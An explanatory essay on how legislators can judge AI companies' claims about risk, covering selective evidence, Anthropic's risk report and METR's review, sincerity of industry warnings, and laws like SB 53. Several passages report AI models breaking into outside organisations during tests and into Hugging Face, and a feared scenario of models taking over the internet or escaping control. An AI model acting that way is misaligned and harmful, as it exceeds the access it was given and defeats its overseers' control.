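Bayes' rule shows how badly this misleads a legislator who initially thinks the product is as likely to be harmful as not. Suppose a study would find harm 60% of the time if the product were harmful and 5% of the time if it were harmless. A study that finds harm then multiplies the odds of harm by 12 (0.6 ÷ 0.05), and one that finds none multiplies them by about 0.42 (0.4 ÷ 0.95).

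| What the legislator sees | Resulting belief that the product is harmful |
|---|---|
| All 20 studies | Over 99.9% |
| Only the eight that missed the harm | 0.1% |
| Those eight and three that found it | 63% |

The last row is closest to what tobacco companies achieved. The legislator has heard from both sides and is only a little more than 50% sure of the answer, although the full set of studies would settle it. The legislator can correct for this by asking how many studies there were in total. If the answer is 20, the legislator can work out what the other 12 probably found.

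James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner simulated this process with computer models in a 2020 paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. The scientists in the models choose between two actions, one of which is slightly better. Those who suspect that it is better keep testing it, share the results with colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no tests but learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees the scientists' results and shows the policymakers only those that make the better action look worse.

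The scientists could reach the right answer while the policymakers became confident of the wrong one, even though the policymakers reasoned correctly from everything they saw. The propagandist did best when studies were small, because small studies more often give misleading results. A larger scientific community also helped the propagandist, since it produced more of these results to choose from. Policymakers did better when they heard from more scientists directly.

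If researchers divided the participants in the 20 studies among five studies instead, each four times as large, each would have about a 98% chance of detecting the harm, according to the standard formulas. There would then be a 92% chance that all five would detect it, leaving the company without a study that missed the harm to publicise.

Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a company that runs its own studies and publishes only the convenient ones. To mislead policymakers on a fixed budget, the company should fund many small studies instead of a few large ones. Journalists who try to be fair by reporting equally on both sides can mislead policymakers in much the same way, even when nobody pays them to. In these models, policymakers don't suspect that somebody has selected the evidence, so a more suspicious legislator should do better.

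AI companies can easily select evidence because they run most of the tests on their own models. A company could test a model for a dangerous ability 20 times and publish only the eight tests that missed it. Advocates can do the reverse. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each test, 20 tests will produce one alarming result on average, and an advocate could cite only that result.

### Signs of manufactured doubt

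Kessler had millions of pages of company documents to work from, but a legislator has to judge whether a company is understating risk before anybody sues. The tobacco and oil records suggest what to look for.

| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company says one thing privately and another publicly | Leaked memos, court exhibits and statements to investors, compared with advertisements and testimony | Staff disagree, and one worried memo may not be the company's view |
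| It funds people who question the harm | Who paid, and whether the researchers held their view before the money came | Somebody has to pay for research, and the results may be sound |
| It demands proof that no study could supply | Whether it can name a result that would change its mind | The evidence may really be weak |
| It stops staff from publishing bad news | How much it publishes on harms and benefits, and what former staff say | Some details are trade secrets or dangerous |

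The third sign is a demand for evidence that no one could ethically collect, and it needs the most care because some sceptics are sincere. Tobacco companies dismissed studies of smokers as mere statistics, but a randomised trial would have meant making half of a group of teenagers, chosen at random, smoke for 30 years. Someone who will accept only a randomised trial in such a case is in effect ruling out any evidence that could be obtained. A sincere sceptic can usually describe a possible finding that would change their mind.

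### AI companies against the signs

AI companies fund the people who study them. In a 2020 paper comparing large technology companies with tobacco companies, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that such money lets companies look responsible, influence which questions academics ask, and find academics who already agree with them.

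This shows that companies have an opportunity to influence research, but not that any professor changed a conclusion. Companies may not need professors to change their conclusions. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in a 2017 model that an industry can bias a field by giving grants to honest scientists whose methods happen to favour its product. The grants let those scientists publish more, and younger scientists copy their methods.

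AI companies can also shape the evidence about their products by choosing which researchers get access to data. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that technology companies create and control most of the data researchers need to study their products' effects. Tobacco companies lacked this power because anybody could buy cigarettes and study smokers.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is essential, but argue that an impossibly high standard of proof makes governments neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. They compare some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the arguments that tobacco companies used in the 1960s and oil companies used in the 1980s. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and document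 tests.

A demand for more evidence before regulating is sometimes sincere. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, in 2024, he complained that it was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems. He then asked a group of experts for one, and the next year he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He probably would not have signed it if he had only wanted to delay regulation.

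The industry's campaigns against AI bills have mostly exaggerated the burden of regulation rather than cast doubt on the danger. In July 2024 Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, complained that two large investors in start-ups, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, were wrongly claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Under the bill, developers risked prosecution only for lying to the government about their safety measures. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Such spending resembles the tobacco campaign in scale, but it is ordinary lobbying and not dishonest in itself.

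There is some evidence that companies restrict what their staff publish. In December 2020 Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, a co-lead of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had asked some scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI, complaining that his research team was turning into an advocate for the company. Neither dispute was about catastrophic risk, but managers who soften a paper on jobs could also soften one on losing control of AI.

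Companies have also played down particular incidents. After Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and were not evidence that the models had bad goals. It later retreated from that position. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in October between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic who included the letter in a list of the company's failings. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. He responded to the full list by listing safety measures that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53 and strict filters against biological weapons.

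### What Anthropic told the public about AI research

The first sign is a gap between a company's private and public statements. It is usually the hardest sign to check because outsiders see only the public ones. In 2026 Anthropic let an outside evaluator see both.

AI companies increasingly use their models to develop better ones. If this makes progress much faster, safety researchers and legislatures may be unable to keep up, so Anthropic has set itself a threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches the threshold when its models are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

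Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of the threshold as "a potential early warning", and reaching it would not be a catastrophe. Anthropic most fears a runaway process, in which a year of AI-driven research improves its models as much as multiplying their computing power by between a thousand and ten billion. But the threshold matters because the company has said it plans to complete several difficult safety measures by the time it gets there. One is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble.

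On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as they stood on 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was yet going twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public wording, "but not yet by a factor of 2", with a private version of the report. In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

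METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read both versions and on 5 November published two documents about them and the company's other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In a passage quoted by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

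Anthropic's public sentence was shading, because the company left out how close its best estimate was to the threshold and that the threshold might already have been crossed. It was not a lie, since it matched that estimate. Suppose a law applied only to risks of 10% or more. An adviser whose best estimate was 9.8% could truthfully tell a legislator that the risk was "below 10%", but would badly mislead them by saying nothing more.

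It is not obvious what Anthropic gained. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might have liked to hear that its research was moving twice as fast. But a company that says "not yet" gets more time to finish the safety measures it has promised. Anthropic may also just have written a cautious sentence without thinking about what it left out.

Anthropic's public position soon changed. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company published an estimate of at least 1.5 alongside a new model in late September. Cotra quotes it telling investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though she reads METR's evidence as showing that it already had. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models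 and its overall rate of progress.

### The evidence METR could not show

METR's second document covers the situation in October. METR staff spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

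The published evidence that AI progress has sped up is mainly a score that combines many benchmarks. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Benchmarks cannot show what caused it, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

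In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators explain that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company told them it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

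Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe. Anthropic had good reason to protect some of it, such as estimates of progress in algorithms, which come close to instructions for building better models. Anthropic also removed details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These might help a rival too, but a legislator would need them to judge how much time is left. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any assessment at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

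Another omission is harder to excuse. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Rivals would learn very little from a rough percentage, and outsiders could use it to test one of the most common claims AI companies make about themselves.

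Anthropic still behaved very differently from the tobacco companies, whose internal documents came out through leaks and lawsuits. It gave the private version to an evaluator, METR, which was free to criticise it and to publish the criticism. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the whole text of their earlier review of the same August report. Anthropic removed nothing, and they kept all their conclusions.

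In the same risk report, the company also volunteered worse news than a research speed-up. For eleven months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), its filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms where contractors rate its models, and about 50,000 people had access. A company trying to hide danger would be very unlikely to publish that.

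Anthropic's record on evidence is weaker. METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February report. METR also agreed there that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Anthropic had used a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". The miscount was probably a slip, but the errors METR found in February and August both made AI's contribution look smaller than the evidence suggested, and a legislator should watch whether the next error does too.

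There are reasons to suspect METR of being too gentle with Anthropic, which makes its finding that the company understated the speed-up more credible. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models for free and depends on them for access. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague with no such conflict had checked that person's work.

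### Where the comparison with tobacco fails

The signs of understatement fit an industry that denies danger, as tobacco companies did, better than one that warns of it publicly. Several leaders of AI companies have said that AI might wipe out humanity, and in September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The signs are still useful because a company can understate what it knows about one model while its chief executive warns about AI in general.

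The science of AI risk is also much less settled than the science of smoking or climate change. By 1964 researchers could compare the deaths of smokers and non-smokers, and by the 1990s climate scientists had a century of temperature records. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. An AI company is correct when it says that experts disagree about the risk of extinction, whereas a tobacco company that said in 1970 that experts disagreed about smoking was misrepresenting them.

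Many of the people who doubt the risk gain nothing by doubting it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly through society, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt and keep control. They may be wrong about the risk, but they have spent years criticising AI companies for exaggerating what their products can do, so it would be unreasonable to claim that they are paid to doubt it.

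Taking an industry's money doesn't prove that a sceptic is insincere. Ronald Fisher, a leading statistician, advised British tobacco manufacturers in the 1950s and insisted that nobody had shown that cigarettes cause cancer. He suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. He probably believed this, since he smoked a pipe and had a lifelong interest in genetics. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959 without mentioning his motives. They pointed out that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so a gene that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a gene.

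Some sceptics work for the industry, but if the adviser tells the legislator only that, the legislator would wrongly conclude that no independent expert doubts the risk. The adviser would do better to explain the sceptics' best argument and answer it, as Cornfield did with Fisher's. A company may then quote Narayanan and Kapoor against the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor are as honest as the eight teams that missed the harm, but the legislator should ask the company which experts it left out.

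## Judging a company's warnings about its own products

Many critics accuse AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI of the opposite fault, exaggerating the danger of their own models because fear is good for business. A legislator who believes this may dismiss the adviser's 10% as part of the same sales campaign.

### The calls for a slowdown

The argument intensified sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X calling for a pause in AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, then estimated a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

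Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for pacing AI development. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second is that OpenAI's models had broken into the company Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. He did not ask companies to stop training models. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators even if its rivals did not.

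On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out taking the company public in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him saying the company had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call.

Others were scornful. In *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Martindale (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the worries "made up". President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, although the Chinese authorities also dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

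### Advertising, distraction and shutting out rivals

Some critics think the warnings are advertisements. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders talk about extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Jones calls this "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word in 2021, but he aimed it mainly at critics outside the industry who accepted companies' inflated claims and presented the promises as threats. Vinsel's version is easier to believe because it doesn't require anyone to intend the promotion. A journalist who repeats Hubinger's 10% without asking where it came from may be advertising Anthropic's models, whatever Hubinger intended.

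Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of lying (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). He says that AI has stopped improving and that the companies train their models to behave alarmingly. He thinks talk of doom props up their valuations before they sell shares, and that a slowdown would give them time to build something as good as the hype. His claim that AI has stopped improving has already been refuted, because a stalled technology could hardly have produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November.

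Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the warnings distract people from present harms. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, she says that companies are talking about extinction again while military AI systems already help to kill people. The analysis lists surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and the companies' own hacking incidents as other neglected subjects. Hacking is a poor example, since Amodei gave a hacking incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down and admitted that Anthropic had had similar ones. Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign that extinction headlines distract readers, but a hearing spent on extinction still leaves executives no time to answer questions about surveillance.

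The remaining charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense, such as by pricing out small rivals. Legislators have good reason to watch for this. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture from research and media reports on the industry.

Companies may also be able to shut out rivals without a new law. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), another version of the Associated Press story, quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. He says the leading companies are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and for suppliers such as Nvidia and Google. Those suppliers can then sell them the computing power that smaller companies also need. Rolfes is describing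 what the warnings may achieve, and he offers no evidence that the executives disbelieve them.

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander called all these stories clearly false. He is hardly neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how AI might destroy humanity, but most of his evidence is public.

He begins with experts who have no company to promote. Besides the surveys of AI researchers, he cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year. LeCun is not worried, and he is the only one of the three who runs an AI company, which is worth about $3 billion.

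This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's further claim that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside, because he gives examples instead of a count.

Alexander also shows that Amodei was worried before he had an AI company to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a long discussion about how to handle the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations would cooperate on safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies to prevent a "catastrophic" race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money. Altman also warned of the danger before he co-founded OpenAI,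 writing in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

People who held these views in 2013 cannot have adopted them to raise the share price of a company founded in 2021. But someone with a long-held, sincere belief can still choose to voice it when doing so is profitable. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was also well behind OpenAI in 2023 and arguably ahead by September 2026, when a slowdown for everyone would suit it better.

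Alexander's last point is that the supposed plot would be "incredibly dumb". Airlines do not attract passengers by announcing that their planes might kill everyone on board. An AI company that frightens the public also makes laws it cannot control more likely, and supporters of those laws will quote the company's own words. This is the weakest of his three points, because companies sometimes run foolish campaigns and can profit from a warning that nobody planned. Anthropic did not plan Coxon's resignation, but according to the Associated Press analysis, both companies used it to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital.

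### What a warning costs

An executive who doesn't believe a warning can issue it as easily as one who does. Economists therefore look for a costly signal, an act that is worthwhile only for a sincere speaker.

Suppose that delaying a new model would cost a company $300 million in sales, and that looking responsible would bring it $200 million in new business. A company that thinks the model is safe would lose $100 million by delaying, so it releases the model. Another company expects an immediate release to cause damage that would cost it $250 million, so it gains $150 million by delaying. Outsiders who see a delay can infer that the company is worried about the model. But if looking responsible were worth $400 million, both companies would delay, and outsiders couldn't tell from a delay whether a company was worried.

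A legislator therefore has to compare what a speaker gave up with what the speaker could expect in return.

| Act | Cost to the speaker | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon resigned from Anthropic | Probably millions of dollars in shares | Public attention |
| Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it | The risk of losing $2 million in shares | Freedom to speak, and credibility for the non-profit he founded |
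| Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 | The chance to reach the market before ChatGPT | A reputation for caution |
| OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models | Some of its lead, depending on the length of the pause | Time to fix problems, and public credit |
| Altman put off OpenAI's share offering | Fresh capital, for now | A better market later |
| Amodei offered to let evaluators into Anthropic | Staff time and possible embarrassment | Trust, and pressure on rivals to do the same |
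| Amodei called on everyone to slow down | Very little until rivals agree | Praise, and perhaps a longer lead |

The resignations are the most convincing evidence. Coxon gave up the money whether or not anybody listened to him. OpenAI later dropped its threat to Kokotajlo's shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. However, the legislator can learn much less from the resignations about the executives who stayed than about the people who left.

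Altman gave up less by delaying OpenAI's IPO than it seems, because the company can still sell the shares later and the stock market was unsettled at the time. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, note that his decision left the next move to Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was also expected to sell shares that year. Anthropic continued its preparations. One financial sacrifice is not enough to show which of two speakers is more sincere. Judged by the share offerings alone, Altman looks more sincere than Amodei, though many people who follow the industry would say the reverse.

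The companies also continue to build the technology they warn about. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that when people sincerely expect AI to destroy the world and still build it at full speed, it is natural to ask whether they belong to a "death cult". He is disagreeing with Alexander about whether worried employees should quit and speak out. Alexander opposes this because he wants to keep another plan possible, in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make their models safer, and release them just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin replies that this amounts to the same thing as a plain bid for dominance, since both plans tell the "good guys" to build powerful AI first.

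An executive who keeps building AI may still believe the warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. So a person who expects others to build it anyway can honestly prefer to build it carefully. But this belief also lets the executive keep a powerful job and a fortune in shares. An insincere executive would benefit just as much from claiming to hold it, so legislators cannot treat it as a sign of sincerity.

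### Sincere, true or self-serving

Critics often treat three questions as one: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is true, and whether the speaker would profit from the policy proposed alongside it. The answers can differ. An executive might invent a danger to impress investors and turn out to be right, as the prisoner in Sartre's "The Wall" does when he lies about where his comrade is hiding.

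Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic's warnings are sincere. But in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he says that the insiders' sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He also says that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, a movement devoted to better reasoning whose members have worried about AI for many years. If he is right, a hundred warnings from that group are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. But Hinton and Bengio made their careers outside the movement, so it cannot explain all the worry.

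Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all serve Anthropic's interests, because they would make its rivals adopt the testing and auditing that it already does. He doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because he expects that people who sat among Anthropic's staff and earned a fifth as much would soon apply for jobs there. He also says that Amodei's fears clearly come second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

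Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asks governments to make other leading companies accept evaluators too, and says some of the coordination he wants will need government support.

A policy can also benefit both the company that proposes it and everyone else. A carmaker that already fits airbags gains when the law requires them, and so do passengers. Asking what a company has left out of its proposal is therefore more useful than asking whether it would benefit. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf mentions an idea that is less comfortable for AI companies. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, wants the commission to hold them liable for the harm their products do. A legislator could learn a lot by asking Anthropic whether it would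 support that too.

Even honest warnings can lead to bad policy. Matthew Petti argues in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer companies. If he is right, legislators should change those decisions, but his argument is not evidence about whether the fear is justified.

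A legislator judging whether a warning is true needs evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. For example, Amodei claimed that AI was speeding up its own development. Jones wrote in October that there was no evidence of this, but METR's assessment of Anthropic the next month provided some. That evidence supports one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, though it does not show that a catastrophe is likely. His fear about the internet is harder to test. He said only that a group of models "could" do what he fears by September 2027, so he will not have been wrong if nothing happens by then.

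If the legislator asks whether Amodei is just selling something, the adviser could answer, "I think he means it. His company would also gain from parts of his plan, so those parts deserve close scrutiny. My 10% estimate doesn't depend on what he says." An adviser whose estimate depends partly on what company insiders say should replace the last sentence with an explanation of how much it does.

### The people who dismiss the danger

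People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which might buy fewer if they slowed down, so Huang has a large financial interest in the view that the worries are made up. Sharka sells a product that competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Trump has made deals that tie the economy more closely to the success of technology companies, and AI has driven much of America's recent growth.

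Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the idea that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. Johnston runs a group that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, so he is not neutral either. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI and deserve scepticism.

A LessWrong post on *reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can use the fear of regulatory capture to defeat a rule, by complaining that the rule would only help the largest firms. The tactic probably works best on people who already distrust large firms. A legislator who hears this complaint can ask which clause of the bill would burden small companies, and whether the critic would support the bill without that clause. A critic who would still oppose the bill probably has some other objection.

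Huang, Sharka and Trump gave up nothing by dismissing the danger, so their statements are no more convincing than a warning from someone who gave up nothing to make it. A safety researcher who told donors that the danger was too small to deserve their money would be more convincing. LeCun's company gives him a reason to reassure people, but Alexander's defence of Amodei applies to him too, because he was saying much the same thing long before he founded the company.

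Some sceptics have no obvious financial stake. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that AI may not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander answered his arguments but also called his public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguished AI safety from AI doom. He has written best-selling books about human progress, so he may have a reputation as an optimist to protect. But that is a weak reason to ignore him, and a legislator who wants to know whether he is right will have to read what he and Alexander wrote.

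## Checking what is said: laws, auditors and whistleblowers

Even if legislators cannot tell whether an AI company believes its own statements, they can ask what would happen to the company if those statements were false. Until recently, very little would have happened unless the company had also misled its investors or customers. A California law aimed at such statements took effect in January 2026.

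### What SB 53 forbids

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

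The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes harms far smaller than extinction. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

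The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a company could break it if it ran 20 tests and publicised only the eight that found no danger. An executive could break the law by exaggerating a danger as well as by hiding one, for example by telling investors that the company's model might end civilisation while privately thinking it harmless.

The ban has a good-faith exception, which covers sincere statements that were also "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so a company that sincerely called its model safe without testing it might fail the second. A company that tested carefully and turned out to be wrong should be protected.

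Only large developers can be fined, and only California's Attorney General can sue for the fine. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Late changes to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

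Some people feared that the ban would make companies stop talking about catastrophic risk, since a company that says nothing cannot mislead anyone. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. Developers send summaries for models they use only internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and the public does not see those summaries.

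### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in March 2026 to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it bars large developers from misleading the public about their safety frameworks, with the same good-faith exception. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the amendment was final, forecast fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

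The European Union concentrates on what companies tell the regulator. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, for each new model, a document arguing that its risks are acceptable. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

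Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers for giving it incorrect or misleading information, as well as for neglecting their other duties. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's fine. But most of what companies send to the Commission stays confidential, so the Act does less to help a voter who reads a misleading press release.

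### Investors and customers

American securities law is much older and covers any company that sells shares. A company may not make an untrue statement of an important fact to investors, or mislead them by leaving out a fact they need to understand what it did say. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that this rule covers half-truths but not silence. It compared a half-truth to a child who ate a whole cake admitting only to having had dessert, and silence to the child saying nothing about it.

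A claim that a model's risk is low is usually an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company that told investors it believed its model was safe, without mentioning that its own safety team disagreed, might mislead them in the same way.

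These rules matter more as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and the usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. But securities law protects only people who buy shares, not everyone who might die in a catastrophe.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on behalf of customers against deceptive business practices, whether or not the company intended to deceive. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The subpoenas seek evidence and are not findings that anyone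 lied. The inquiry could discourage honest warnings, because the president, who appoints the commissioners, has called talk of risks to humanity a hoax. There is no sign so far that the commission is using the inquiry to discourage such warnings.

| Law | Whose statements it covers | What it forbids | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Misleading anyone about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
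| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million |
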